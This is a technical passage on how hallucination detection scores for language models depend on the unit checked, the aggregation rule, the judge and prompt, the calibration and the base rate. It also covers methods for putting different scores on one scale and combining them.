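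Two versions of the same method can score the same answer differently if they divide it into different units. For example, a model might answer, "Canberra is Australia's capital, was founded in 1927, lies inland and is smaller than Sydney. It has a national gallery." Only the founding date is wrong (it was 1913). One of the two sentences contains an error, so scoring by sentence gives 0.50. Scoring by claim gives 0.20, because one of the five claims is wrong. A version that extracts more claims might add "Canberra is a city" and "Canberra is in Australia", which lowers the score to one in seven, or 0.14.

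These differences can affect how a team's answers rank against each other. Splitting by claim lowers the score of an answer with one error in a sentence that contains several claims, but doesn't change the score of an answer whose sentences each contain one claim.

The choice of comparison in the second step also affects the scale. Some methods compare each claim with the whole text of every sampled answer. Others split the samples into claims too, find the closest match for each claim in each sample, and average the similarity of those matches. Longer samples usually contain more claims, and so more candidates for the closest match, which tends to lower the hallucination score.

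In tests on several models and datasets, Bouchard and colleagues found that scoring claims generally worked better than scoring sentences. Checking whether the full sampled answers entail each claim did at least as well as the more complicated claim-level methods. This favors the simpler method, but its scores still depend on how the splitter divides the text into claims.

### The average claim or the worst one

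Suppose one in ten of an answer's claims is unsupported. If the method averages over claims, the answer scores 0.1. If the method counts the whole answer as hallucinated when any claim is unsupported, it scores 1. Both scores correctly summarize the same verdicts, but any threshold between them flags the answer only under the second rule.

With graded scores, the two rules can also rank answers differently. Suppose answer A has nine claims that score 0.05 and one that scores 0.90, while answer B has ten claims that all score 0.30. Answer A has the lower average (0.135 against 0.30) but the higher maximum (0.90 against 0.30). A reviewer looking for a single serious error would want to see A first, and one looking for generally unreliable answers would start with B.

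The worst-claim rule is also harder on long answers. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 5% of sound claims, independently of each other. The chance that it flags an entirely sound answer with n claims is

$$1 - 0.95^n$$

Two versions of a method that checks each claim can score the same answer differently if one uses the worst claim and the other averages over all claims. Suppose the method wrongly flags 5% of correct claims, and these errors are independent. The chance that a fully correct answer has at least one flagged claim is then 23% for five claims, 40% for ten and 64% for twenty. The average doesn't rise with length, because about 5% of the claims in a correct answer are flagged however long it is. But an average can hide a dangerous error in a long answer that is otherwise correct.

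Human labels involve the same choice. Agnimo and colleagues counted how many of the 1,959 RAGTruth answers from each model would be hallucinated if any text marked by the annotators were enough, or if at least 10% or 25% of the tokens had to be marked:

| Model | Any marked text | At least 10% | At least 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 62% | 26% | 7% |
| Llama 2 13B | 57% | 24% | 5% |
| Mistral 7B | 67% | 32% | 8% |

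The first rule gives rates about nine to twelve times as high as the last, depending on the model, from the same annotations. The three models stay in the same order, but the order of the two Llama models depends on the rule if only unsupported additions count and contradictions don't. The larger model then has slightly more hallucinated answers than the smaller one under the "any" rule (858 against 849) but clearly fewer under the 10% rule (279 against 338).

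### Separate claims or whole summaries

A detector trained to compare two texts can check each claim in a summary separately or check the whole summary at once. Tamber and colleagues tested seven trained detectors both ways, using a Llama model to extract the claims. They report *balanced accuracy*, which averages the share of hallucinated summaries that the detector flags and the share of sound summaries that it passes, so guessing gives 50%.

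The table shows three of the detectors. AggreFact contains summaries by older models, and TofuEval contains summaries of meetings. HHEM is Vectara's open detector.

| Detector | Unit checked | AggreFact | RAGTruth | TofuEval | FaithBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HHEM-2.1-Open | claim | 73.2% | 67.7% | 60.9% | 66.7% |
| HHEM-2.1-Open | whole summary | 76.6% | 64.4% | 69.4% | 52.6% |
| AlignScore-large | claim | 73.9% | 67.9% | 56.1% | 62.8% |
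| AlignScore-large | whole summary | 72.7% | 52.8% | 57.4% | 50.3% |
| Bespoke-MiniCheck | claim | 74.3% | 73.3% | 76.9% | 60.1% |
| Bespoke-MiniCheck | whole summary | 79.9% | 79.4% | 78.8% | 55.7% |

All seven detectors did better on FaithBench when they checked claims than when they read whole summaries, but five of the seven did better on AggreFact with whole summaries. The choice also changes which detector looks best on FaithBench, where HHEM leads Bespoke-MiniCheck by 6.6 points on claims but trails it by 3.1 points on whole summaries.

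The FaithBench comparison is somewhat unfair to HHEM because FaithBench chose its articles partly by HHEM's verdicts on whole summaries. This selection partly explains HHEM's low accuracy there. But AlignScore-large, which was not used in the selection, gains almost as much from checking claims (12.5 points, against 14.1 for HHEM).

### The prompt

For judge models, Tamber and colleagues compared three prompts. One gives the judge a list of claims to verify, as in RAGAS, a toolkit for testing AI applications. The other two ask about the whole summary. The first of these comes from FACTS Grounding, a benchmark for answers based on documents, and the second asks the judge to reason step by step. These are the balanced accuracies, averaged over the same four datasets:

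| Judge | List of claims | FACTS Grounding | Step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.8% | 58.6% | 58.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 70.8% | 67.4% | 75.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 72.3% | 74.4% | 73.2% |
| GPT-4o | 73.0% | 76.6% | 77.4% |
| o3-mini | 72.1% | 75.0% | 76.2% |

The first column differs from the others in both wording and unit, so only a comparison of the last two isolates the effect of the prompt. Switching between those two prompts changes GPT-4o's average accuracy by less than one point, but Qwen's by eight. On the meeting summaries alone, Qwen's accuracy rises from 68.8% with the FACTS prompt to 83.4% with the step-by-step one. Llama 3.3 is more accurate than Qwen with the FACTS prompt but less accurate with the step-by-step prompt. All three models are well behind current ones, so the table is better evidence that prompts need testing than that any of these models is the best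 judge.

The number of examples in a judge's prompt also affects its scores. As Tamber and colleagues added more annotated summaries to FaithJudge's prompt, the judge caught noticeably more hallucinations and raised slightly more false alarms. The same judge will therefore tend to give a higher hallucination rate with nine examples than with two, even on identical summaries.

### The judge model

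Tamber and colleagues also kept the FaithJudge method and changed only the judge. Three models each wrote 511 answers, and the same three models judged all of them. The table shows how many answers each judge counted as hallucinated.

| Model that wrote the answers | o3-mini as judge | Gemini 2.0 Flash as judge | Llama 4 Maverick as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 52 | 31 | 71 |
| o3-mini | 64 | 29 | 94 |
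| Llama 4 Maverick | 105 | 72 | 110 |

Changing the judge mostly raises or lowers the hallucination rates and hardly changes the order of the models. The rate for o3-mini's answers is 5.7% with one judge, 12.5% with another and 18.4% with the third. Llama 4 Maverick is last with all three judges, and the other two models change places only when Gemini is the judge, with a difference of two answers between them.

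Differences in how strict the judges are barely show up in their accuracy. On each of the four sets of human-labelled answers that Tamber and colleagues used, the three judges' balanced accuracies were within five points of each other. Balanced accuracy gives equal weight to missed hallucinations and false alarms, so a lenient judge and a strict one can have the same balanced accuracy.

Agnimo and colleagues used a judge to supply the labels for testing 45 uncertainty scores. To check whether their results depended on the judge, they replaced Llama 3.1 70B with Qwen 2.5 72B and kept the answers and uncertainty scores the same.

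On short factual questions, the two judges differed most in how many answers they excluded as refusals or as impossible to verify. Of the smaller Llama model's 2,000 answers, the Llama judge excluded 233 and the Qwen judge excluded 511. The error rates among the remaining answers were close, at 93% with the Llama judge and 90% with the Qwen judge. As a share of all 2,000 answers, the errors come to 82% and 67%. Someone comparing two such rates would need to know how the excluded answers were counted.

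Qwen counted fewer long answers as hallucinated than the other judge did, but the two judges ranked the 45 uncertainty scores by AUROC in nearly the same order. The rank correlation was at least 0.91 in all nine combinations of task and model. A researcher could therefore use either judge and reach nearly the same conclusion about which scores work best.

Agnimo and colleagues attribute this to the judges ranking the answers similarly in quality. That holds for the two Llama models' long answers, where the judges' quality ratings had a correlation of 0.93 or higher. For Mistral, the correlation was only 0.43, and the two judges gave the same label to just 72% of the answers. The judges therefore disagreed about which of Mistral's answers were bad, yet the uncertainty scores kept their ranking.

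One possible reason is that AUROC averages over about 2,000 answers. If a judge's mistakes are unrelated to the uncertainty scores, every AUROC's distance from 0.5 shrinks by the same proportion. A score with an AUROC of 0.70 might drop to 0.62 and one with 0.60 to 0.56, so the better score still ranks higher. Averaging doesn't correct individual verdicts, so a team that uses the judge itself as its detector would get a different verdict on more than a quarter of Mistral's long answers if it replaced Llama with Qwen.

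## Does a score of 0.8 mean an 80% chance of hallucination?

Usually it doesn't. A score of 0.8 means an 80% chance of hallucination only if the score is calibrated, and most detection methods have no calibration step. Some raw scores are probabilities of a different event. For example, one minus the sequence probability is the chance that the model would have generated a different output. Other scores aren't probabilities at all, such as the share of claims that a judge model marks as unsupported.

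Finding out how often answers that score 0.8 are hallucinated requires collecting such answers and checking them. Training a probe includes this step, because the probe learns from labelled answers. For the other methods, only an experiment can show what probability a score corresponds to.

### Good rankings from meaningless numbers

AUROC, the usual test of a detector, can't show whether a score is calibrated, because it depends only on the order of the scores. Replacing every score s with s/10, s³, or any other strictly increasing function of s preserves their order and any ties, so the AUROC doesn't change.

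Suppose detector A gives 100 answers a score of 0.2 and another 100 a score of 0.8, and that 20 answers in the first group and 80 in the second are hallucinated. Detector A is perfectly calibrated. A hallucinated answer scores higher than a sound one in 64% of pairs and ties with it in 32%. Ties count as half, so the AUROC is 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.80. Detectors B and C rescale A's scores:

| Detector | Score of the safer group | Score of the riskier group | AUROC | ECE |
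|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |
| B (A divided by 10) | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| C (0.9 plus a tenth of A) | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.45 |

If the scores are read as probabilities, B gives every answer a hallucination risk below 10%, while C gives every answer a risk above 90%. All three methods would still tie on a benchmark that ranks by AUROC.

*OpenHalDet*, a benchmark of this kind, compares 16 detectors on 17 datasets, mainly by AUROC and secondarily by running cost. On answers from a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, a score based on the words that repeated answers share had an average AUROC of 0.69. The model's stated confidence averaged only 0.58, although it is much closer in form to a probability. Perplexity, which in its standard form is never below 1, reached an AUROC of 0.83 on tool-use tasks with a larger Llama model. These results are useful to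 a team that wants to sort answers for review, but they don't measure how many of the answers at a given score are hallucinated.

### Six scores from 0 to 1

Cherif measured calibration as well as ranking. Four small open models, with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, each answered 50 questions from TruthfulQA, 50 from Natural Questions (real Google searches) and 50 grade-school science questions. About 56.5% of the 600 answers were hallucinated, according to an automatic comparison with reference answers. All six methods give scores from 0 to 1, and Cherif calculated the ECE using ten bins.

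| Method | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy (flipped) | 0.527 | 0.083 |
| Entailment by a source text | 0.584 | 0.368 |
| Self-consistency | 0.638 | 0.372 |
| Self-evaluation | 0.688 | 0.390 |
| Judge model (flipped) | 0.510 | 0.392 |
| Retrieval and entailment (flipped) | 0.454 | 0.510 |

Most self-consistency scores were low, and they understated the risk. Answers that scored between 0.05 and 0.20 were hallucinated 39% to 69% of the time, depending on the bin. The entailment method had the opposite problem, with 74% of its scores above 0.9. Cherif attributes these high scores to the NLI model's tendency to find entailment in fluent text, but the published formula subtracts entailment from 1, so that tendency would produce low scores. Either the explanation or the formula doesn't match what the software did.

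When scores barely vary, the ECE depends mostly on how close their average happens to be to the base rate. The gaps in the separate bins can't average out to less than the overall gap, so

$$\mathrm{ECE} \geq \left|\,\bar{s} - \bar{h}\,\right|$$

where s̄ is the average score and h̄ is the share of answers that are hallucinated. If every score falls on the same side of the observed frequency, the two sides are equal.

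The retrieval method gave nearly every answer a score of about 0.94. Cherif flipped the scores of three methods, including this one, because they seemed to run backwards, and this turned 0.94 into 0.06. The difference between 0.565 and 0.06 is 0.505, almost all of the reported ECE of 0.510. Without the flip, the same calculation gives about 0.375, similar to the entailment method. Cherif's remark that flipping has no effect on calibration is therefore wrong.

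Flipping the scores didn't improve this method's overall ranking either. Across all 600 answers, the AUROC was 0.454 after the flip, which implies 0.546 before it, so the original direction was better. On TruthfulQA alone, the original scores did run backwards, with an AUROC of 0.38. The better direction therefore differed between TruthfulQA and the three question sets combined, and Cherif chose the direction using the same answers on which the results are reported.

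Semantic entropy's low ECE is also less impressive than it looks. After the flip, a question whose five sampled answers all agree gets a score of 1, the highest possible risk. That might suit small models that converge on popular misconceptions, but the method's inventors intended agreement to indicate low risk. The flipped score also hardly separates hallucinated answers from sound ones, with an AUROC of 0.527. Cherif suggests using semantic entropy where decisions depend on the size of the risk, but a score with such a low AUROC can provide little more than the average risk.

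The sample is also small. If 600 answers are spread evenly over ten bins and about half are hallucinated in each, chance alone gives a perfectly calibrated score an ECE of about 0.05. The results come from a single run on models far smaller than those most people use, so the exact values may not carry over. The study is better evidence that six scores with the same range can be wrong by very different amounts and in different directions.

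### Two larger studies

Bouchard and colleagues measured both properties for individual claims in long answers. Five models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o, wrote biographies and short texts on science and geography, and a judge model checked each claim against Wikipedia. The scores are confidences, so higher means more likely to be correct. Turning them into hallucination scores doesn't change the ECE, because the score and the observed frequency are both subtracted from 1. (Cherif's flip reversed only the score.)

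These are the results for claims in Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographies:

| Score | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness | 0.80 | 0.14 |
| Entailment by sampled answers | 0.79 | 0.12 |
| PageRank | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| No contradiction by sampled answers | 0.72 | 0.19 |
| Stated confidence | 0.65 | 0.21 |
| Exact match of repeated answers about the claim | 0.60 | 0.42 |

PageRank ranks claims almost as well as entailment does, but its calibration error is nearly six times as large. It is computed on a network that links each claim to the sampled answers that entail it, and a claim's score is the share of time that a random walk through the network spends there. These shares add up to 1, and a typical network here has about 66 distinct claims and ten or so answers, so most claims score around 0.01. Since 72% of the claims were correct, a typical score is about 0.71 too low to be read as a probability.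 A claim with a PageRank of 0.03 may be very likely to be correct, even though the score looks like a 3% chance.

Entailment was the most dependable of these scores, with an ECE between 0.10 and 0.17 for all ten combinations of model and question set. The no-contradiction score uses the same NLI model and the same sampled answers, but its ECE ranged from 0.16 to 0.61. The ECE of stated confidence ranged from 0.06 to 0.28. Knowing that a score is "NLI-based" or "stated by the model" is therefore not enough to predict its calibration.

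The same method can also be well calibrated for sentences and badly calibrated for claims. In the biographies, the exact-match score had an ECE of 0.42 for claims but 0.10 for sentences, with similar AUROCs (0.60 and 0.63). A likely reason is the difference in base rates. Only 46% of the sentences were correct, compared with 72% of the claims, because one wrong detail makes a whole sentence incorrect.

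A still larger study is by Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*. They tested four methods on 685,000 answers to science and mathematics questions, written by 12 open models with up to 120 billion parameters. Three of the methods were poorly calibrated:

- P(True) was close to 1 for most answers from many models, whether they were right or wrong.
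- Stated confidence kept returning to a few values, most of them high.
- Claim-Conditioned Probability multiplies a confidence for every token, so it sank towards zero in long answers, as sequence probability does.

Only answer consistency, the share of ten sampled answers that reach the same conclusion, was well calibrated across models and question sets.

A separate experiment by Müller and colleagues suggests why P(True) fails. They had models answer multiple-choice questions with a single letter and recorded the probability of each letter. Many instruction-tuned models (those trained to follow users' requests) put almost all the probability on one letter, much more so than the versions without that training. P(True) relies on the same kind of token probability. Some reasoning models, such as DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3, kept a wider spread, but OpenAI's gpt-oss models did not. Once scores have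 collapsed to near 0 or 1, recalibration can't restore the lost differences between answers.

Müller and colleagues also warn that a collapsed score can have a deceptively low ECE, so they show the distribution of scores alongside it. They had to leave out methods whose scores have no fixed range, because ECE can't be computed for them. These include perplexity and EigenScore, which *OpenHalDet* ranks by AUROC.

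Consistency was well calibrated in Müller and colleagues' study but badly calibrated in Cherif's, where the small models' sampled answers mostly agreed even when they were wrong. Repeated errors may explain much of the difference. Müller and colleagues acknowledge that a model that gives the same wrong answer ten times will get full confidence, but they found no sign that this was common on their questions. Cherif used TruthfulQA, which is designed to bring out common misconceptions. Müller and colleagues also compared only a final number or a verdict on one option, so there was little doubt about whether two answers agreed. Cherif compared whole answers, and describes the measure inconsistently, first as shared claims and then as similarity of meaning. A lenient measure of similarity would also keep the hallucination scores low.

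The good result for consistency is therefore strongest for questions with one short, checkable answer. The entailment scores of Bouchard and colleagues are closer to the task of checking a biography or a summary, but with an ECE of 0.10 to 0.17, a score of 0.8 could easily correspond to a probability of 65% or 95%.

### One detector, four base rates

Even a detector that works equally well everywhere gives warnings that mean different things in different places. Suppose it flags 80% of hallucinated answers and 10% of sound ones. If π is the base rate, the chance that a flagged answer is hallucinated is

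$$P(H = 1 \mid \text{flag}) = \frac{0.8\,\pi}{0.8\,\pi + 0.1\,(1 - \pi)}$$

If 500 of 1,000 answers are hallucinated (a base rate of 50%), the detector flags 400 of them and 50 of the 500 sound answers, so 400 of its 450 flags (89%) are right. If 50 are hallucinated (a base rate of 5%), it flags 40 of them and 95 of the 950 sound answers, so only 40 of its 135 flags (30%) are right.

The table adds the two extreme base rates from Cherif's tests, 2.5% for the school science questions and 93% for TruthfulQA.

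| Base rate | Flagged answers that are hallucinated | Unflagged answers that are hallucinated |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 17% | 0.6% |
| 5% | 30% | 1.2% |
| 50% | 89% | 18% |
| 93% | 99% | 75% |

An answer that passes the detector on TruthfulQA is more than four times as likely to be hallucinated as one that fails it on the science questions. Real detectors rarely keep the same 80% and 10% rates on such different questions, so the actual gap could be larger or smaller.

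A score calibrated on a set where half the answers are hallucinated will overstate the risk on a set where few are, even if it separates hallucinated answers from sound ones equally well on both. AUROC doesn't reveal this error, because it doesn't depend on how many answers of each kind there are.

This also affects the self-consistency results. When Cherif sorted the 600 answers into eight equal groups by self-consistency score, the share of hallucinated answers rose from 36% in the lowest-scoring group (average score 0.07) to 73% in the highest-scoring group (average score 0.43). Those percentages are averages over three very different sets of questions. The 36% would badly mislead a user who asks only school science questions, since only 2.5% of the answers to those questions were hallucinated.

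### What a threshold of 0.5 means

With a calibrated score, a threshold of 0.5 flags answers that are more likely than not to be hallucinated. This threshold is best only if a false alarm is as bad as a missed hallucination. A raw score of 0.5 is just the middle of the scale. For a judge model, it means half the claims lack support, and for pairwise disagreement, it means half the pairs of sampled answers disagree.

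On the 600 answers in Cherif's study, a threshold of 0.5 would flag at least 74% with the entailment method but only a small minority with self-consistency, whose scores mostly lie between 0.1 and 0.3. With the retrieval method, it would flag nearly every answer before the flip and almost none after it. The answers are the same in every case, and 56.5% of them are hallucinated. A published hallucination rate based on a threshold of 0.5, such as Vectara's, therefore depends on what 0.5 means for that particular detector.

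Thresholds chosen from data can fail too when a team moves them to another score. Bouchard and colleagues tested this on Llama 4 Maverick's answers using F1, which combines precision (the share of accepted sentences that are correct) with recall (the share of correct sentences that are accepted):

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

For sentences in biographies, an entailment score had an F1 of 0.63 with its own threshold, but 0.40 with one tuned for a similarity score. Texts with no measured similarity get a similarity score of 0.5, so a sensible threshold for that score is probably far too strict for entailment.

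Reusing a score's threshold on a new dataset seemed to work much better, lowering F1 by at most 0.03 for claims and 0.05 for sentences. But the two datasets have similar shares of wrong claims (31% and 27%), and F1 is a weak test here because accepting every claim would give about 0.81 on the biographies and 0.85 on the science and geography texts. The tuned thresholds reached 0.81 to 0.85.

Cherif moved thresholds between datasets with very different hallucination rates and measured F1 for finding hallucinations. Thresholds tuned on TruthfulQA had an average F1 of 0.82 on Natural Questions, where 74% of answers were hallucinated, but only 0.06 on the school science questions. Flagging every answer would have given 0.85 and 0.05, respectively, so the thresholds apparently flagged almost everything.

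A team without a calibrated score can set its threshold by rank. Bouchard and colleagues removed the lowest-confidence half of the claims from Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographies, and the share of correct claims rose from 72% to about 90%. This method works with any scoring scale, but it sets the share of claims removed, not the risk of error among those that remain. The same rule would delete half the claims from a set where nearly all were true.

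## Can scores from different methods be put on one scale?

A team can convert scores from any two methods to the same range, but the meaning of the converted scores depends on the data used to convert them. Some conversions use only the scores, while others also need answers that someone has labelled as hallucinated or not.

| Conversion | Data it needs | What 0.8 means afterwards |
|---|---|---|
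| Min-max rescaling | the lowest and highest scores | 80% of the way from the lowest score to the highest |
| Percentile rank | scores of many typical answers | 80% of those answers score the same or lower |
| Platt scaling | labelled answers | an estimated 80% risk, if the risk follows an S-shaped curve |
| Isotonic regression | more labelled answers | an estimated 80% risk, if the risk never falls as the score rises |
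| Calibration within subgroups | labelled answers from each subgroup | an estimated 80% risk in each subgroup |
| Conformal p-value | sound examples only | about 80% of sound examples score at least as high |

An 0.8 is a warning in the first five rows and a reassurance in the last.

### Rescaling without labels

Min-max rescaling moves the lowest score in a set to 0 and the highest to 1:

$$s' = \frac{s - s_{\min}}{s_{\max} - s_{\min}}$$

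Suppose two detectors score the same five answers in nats, and the last two answers are hallucinated:

| Answer | Detector A | Detector B | A rescaled | B rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (sound) | 0.0 | 2 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 2 (sound) | 0.4 | 5 | 0.20 | 0.03 |
| 3 (sound) | 0.8 | 8 | 0.40 | 0.06 |
| 4 (hallucinated) | 1.6 | 20 | 0.80 | 0.18 |
| 5 (hallucinated) | 2.0 | 102 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The detectors rank the answers in the same order, but answer 4 has a rescaled score of 0.80 from detector A and 0.18 from detector B. A threshold of 0.5 therefore catches both hallucinations with detector A but only one with detector B. The difference comes from detector B's extreme score for answer 5. Without that answer, detector B's rescaled score for answer 4 would be 1.00.

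The formula also doesn't use the labels. If all five answers were sound, the rescaled scores would not change, and answer 5 would still get the highest possible score. Yaldiz and colleagues offer both min-max rescaling and isotonic regression in their library, and write that mapping scores to a common interval allows "meaningful comparison across methods". That is reasonable for isotonic regression, which uses labels, but min-max rescaling only gives the methods a shared range. Cherif's six scores all ran from 0 to 1 and had very different calibration errors, which suggests that a shared range isn't enough to make scores comparable.

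Percentile ranks solve the problem of extreme scores. The converted score is the share of answers in a reference set that score the same or lower, so answer 4 gets 0.80 from both detectors. If two detectors rank the answers in the same order, each answer gets the same percentile from both. This is enough for a team that wants to replace one tool with another and keep reviewing the riskiest 20% of answers.

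A percentile shows how an answer ranks against others, but not how likely it is to be hallucinated. If 5% of the answers are hallucinated, at most 25% of the riskiest 20% can be hallucinated, however good the detector is. The percentile also depends on the reference set, so the same answer gets a lower percentile when it is compared with harder material.

Converting scores to percentiles puts two methods on one scale, which makes their disagreements easier to see but doesn't remove them. Huang and colleagues give two of GPT-3.5's answers to trivia questions. Asked what NASA had announced it had detected on Mars, the model answered "Possible signs of life", when the right answer was flowing water. Asked which singer had a hit with "Feel Like Making Love", it correctly answered Roberta Flack. Negative log-likelihood put the wrong answer at the 93rd percentile of uncertainty and the right one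 at the 5th. Semantic entropy put the wrong answer at the 81st and the right one at the 86th, so the two methods disagree about how uncertain the model was about Roberta Flack.

### Fitting a curve to labelled answers

To turn a score into a risk, someone has to check how often answers with that score are hallucinated. *Platt scaling* assumes that the risk follows an S-shaped curve. *Classifier Calibration at Scale* (2026), a comparison of calibration methods, gives the formula as

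$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{A s + B}}$$

where s is the raw score. The fitting procedure usually chooses A and B to make the observed labels as probable as possible. For a score that rises with risk, A is negative.

Suppose the fit for a detector with scores from 0 to 1 gives A = −4 and B = 3. A raw score of 0.5 then becomes a risk of 27%, and even a raw score of 1 becomes only 73%. For a second detector, which scores in nats, suppose the fit gives A = −0.5 and B = 2. A score of 6 nats also becomes 73%, so it means the same thing as a raw 1 from the first detector, provided that both curves fit.

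*Isotonic regression* drops the assumption about shape. It requires only that the risk never falls as the score rises, and it finds the fitted values f(s) that minimise the squared distance from the labels y:

$$\min_f \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left(y_i - f(s_i)\right)^2 \quad \text{subject to } f(s_i) \le f(s_j) \text{ whenever } s_i \le s_j$$

The usual algorithm, *pool adjacent violators*, requires only sorting and averaging, as *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) explains. For example, eight answers sorted from lowest to highest score might have the labels 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, where 1 means hallucinated.

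1. The first two labels are both 0, so they can stay.
2. The third label is 1 and the fourth is 0. The risk would fall here, so the algorithm pools the two answers and gives both their average, 0.5.
3. The fifth and sixth labels are 1, but the seventh is 0. Pooling the sixth and seventh gives 0.5, which is below the fifth answer's 1, so the fifth has to join them. The average of the three is 0.67.
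4. The eighth label is 1, which is above 0.67, so it stays.

| Answer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Fitted risk | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1 |

A new answer whose raw score falls within the range of scores for answers 5 to 7 gets a risk of 67%. The calculation uses only the order of the raw scores, so it doesn't matter whether they were probabilities, nats or distances.

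Eight answers are far too few for a reliable fit. The fitted risk of 100% at the top is based on one answer, and the 0% at the bottom on two. Fitting raises the AUROC on these eight answers from 0.75 to 0.84, because pooling turned some wrongly ordered pairs into ties. But the scores were fitted and tested on the same labels, so there is no reason to expect this gain on new answers.

*Calibration Meets Reality* (2025) describes the trade-off between Platt scaling and isotonic regression. Platt scaling makes better use of a small set of labels if the true curve is S-shaped, but gives biased results if it isn't. Isotonic regression can follow any rising curve but tends to overfit small sets.

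### How well the fitted conversions work

In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph* (2025), Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues tested four conversions on a large set of uncertainty scores. Linear scaling and quantile scaling use no labels, but the other two do. One groups scores into bins and replaces each score with the average quality of the answers in its bin. The other is a version of isotonic regression that joins the steps with sloping lines so that different scores stay different. They fitted each conversion on training data from several tasks together, including question answering, translation and summarisation, and measured its squared error on separate test data.

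The two methods fitted to quality, binning and isotonic regression, had clearly lower errors for almost every uncertainty score. Linear scaling, quantile scaling and isotonic regression all ranked answers about as well as the original scores did. Binning can reorder answers, because a bin with higher uncertainty may happen to have better answers, so Vashurin and colleagues recommend isotonic regression.

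Their converted scores, however, are fitted to predict AlignScore, a model's rating of how well an answer agrees with a reference answer, rather than the probability of hallucination. A converted confidence of 0.8 means an expected rating of 0.8. That could describe a group of answers that are all slightly off, or a group in which four out of five are perfect and the fifth is worthless.

*Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) applied this process to three judge models that rated diagnoses on a scale with a maximum of 5. The judges were stricter than a panel of experts. The study used 330 expert evaluations to fit twelve isotonic curves, one for each judge on each of four ratings, such as clinical reasoning and patient safety. Afterwards, the judges agreed with each other much better. Their average ratings also matched the experts', which the method guarantees on the data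 used for fitting.

But the curves raised every rating towards a fixed maximum, which squeezed the ratings into a narrower range. That alone may explain part of the better agreement. Three judges who rate nearly everything between 4 and 5 can't be far apart, even if they disagree about which diagnoses are best.

### Calibration within subgroups

A single curve can be right on average and wrong for every kind of question. Suppose 200 answers get a converted risk of 20%. Half are about the capitals of US states, and 5 of those are wrong. The other half are citations of academic papers, and 35 of those are wrong. Overall, 40 of the 200 answers are wrong, or 20%, so the score is calibrated. But it is four times too high for capitals and much too low for citations. *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues, 2024) uses these two kinds of question to argue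 that ordinary calibration is too weak a guarantee.

*Multicalibration* asks for correct frequencies within many groups at once, including groups that overlap. A question can be both about mathematics and at high-school level, for example. The procedure goes roughly as follows:

1. Form the groups, either by clustering similar questions or by asking a language model yes-or-no questions about each one.
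2. Find the combination of group and score level with the largest error, giving more weight to common combinations.
3. Shift the scores in that combination by the average error.
4. Repeat until no combination has a large error, or until the scores stop improving on labelled answers kept aside for this purpose.

Detommaso and colleagues tested several versions on P(True) scores from four open models. The table shows the average squared calibration error for five topics from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. The middle column shows the results of using a single curve for all topics, a method closely related to Platt scaling.

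| Topic | Raw score | One curve for all topics | Multicalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics | 0.178 | 0.021 | 0.019 |
| Security | 0.149 | 0.038 | 0.024 |
| Law | 0.126 | 0.010 | 0.009 |
| Computer science | 0.082 | 0.037 | 0.025 |
| Miscellaneous | 0.026 | 0.032 | 0.030 |

These figures are squared, so the drop in law from 0.126 to 0.009 means a typical gap shrank from about 35 percentage points to 9. The single curve produced most of that improvement. Multicalibration added a useful amount in security and computer science but very little in law. In the miscellaneous group, both methods were slightly worse than no calibration at all. A team with few labels should probably fit one curve first, then check whether any important subgroup is badly off. Detommaso and colleagues warn that the guarantee covers only questions like those in the calibration set.

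A score's meaning can also depend on the other scores in the same question. *From Atomic Evidence to Logical Composition* (2026) deals with multiple-choice options that combine several answers, each with its own score. Scores of 0.91 and 0.86 support one conclusion if the question's other scores are near 0.9 and a different one if they are near 0.2. Platt scaling and isotonic regression can't account for this because they convert each score on its own. The paper therefore fits a logistic curve that also uses a score's rank within the question and its distance from the question's average.

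### Combining several scores

Once scores are on one scale, it becomes natural to combine them. An early test is by Valentin, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Effective Hallucination Detection for LLMs*. They calibrated ten scores with a form of multicalibration and measured the result by the *Brier score*, the average squared gap between a predicted probability and what happened (1 or 0). Lower is better. These are some of the results for Mistral 7B's answers to trivia questions:

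| Score | Brier score, raw | Brier score, calibrated |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse perplexity | 0.536 | 0.203 |
| P(True) | 0.247 | 0.182 |
| Stated confidence | 0.233 | 0.179 |
| Contradiction by ten sampled answers | 0.150 | 0.143 |

The reported accuracies imply that about 31% of the answers were hallucinated. Giving every answer a risk of 31% would produce a Brier score of 0.214, and the raw P(True) did worse than that until it was calibrated. Calibration made little difference to the contradiction score, which was already close to a probability, and on FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, it slightly worsened the best raw score (from 0.058 to 0.063).

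To combine the scores, Valentin and colleagues converted each one to its log-odds and fitted a logistic regression to the labels:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \sum_{n=1}^{N} \beta_n \ln\frac{s_n}{1-s_n}$$

The weights β measure how much each score adds once the others are known, so two scores that carry the same information don't count twice. The combination had a Brier score of 0.111 on the trivia questions, compared with 0.143 for the best single score. It also had the best Brier score among the calibrated methods on the other three datasets, but by much smaller margins. On one of those three, its F1 was lower than P(True)'s.

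After calibration, the scores were still less correlated with each other than Valentin and colleagues expected for measures of a single phenomenon. The scores now had a common unit, but the methods still flagged different answers. This makes it harder to substitute one score for another, but it helps when combining them, because a combination gains from scores that make different mistakes.

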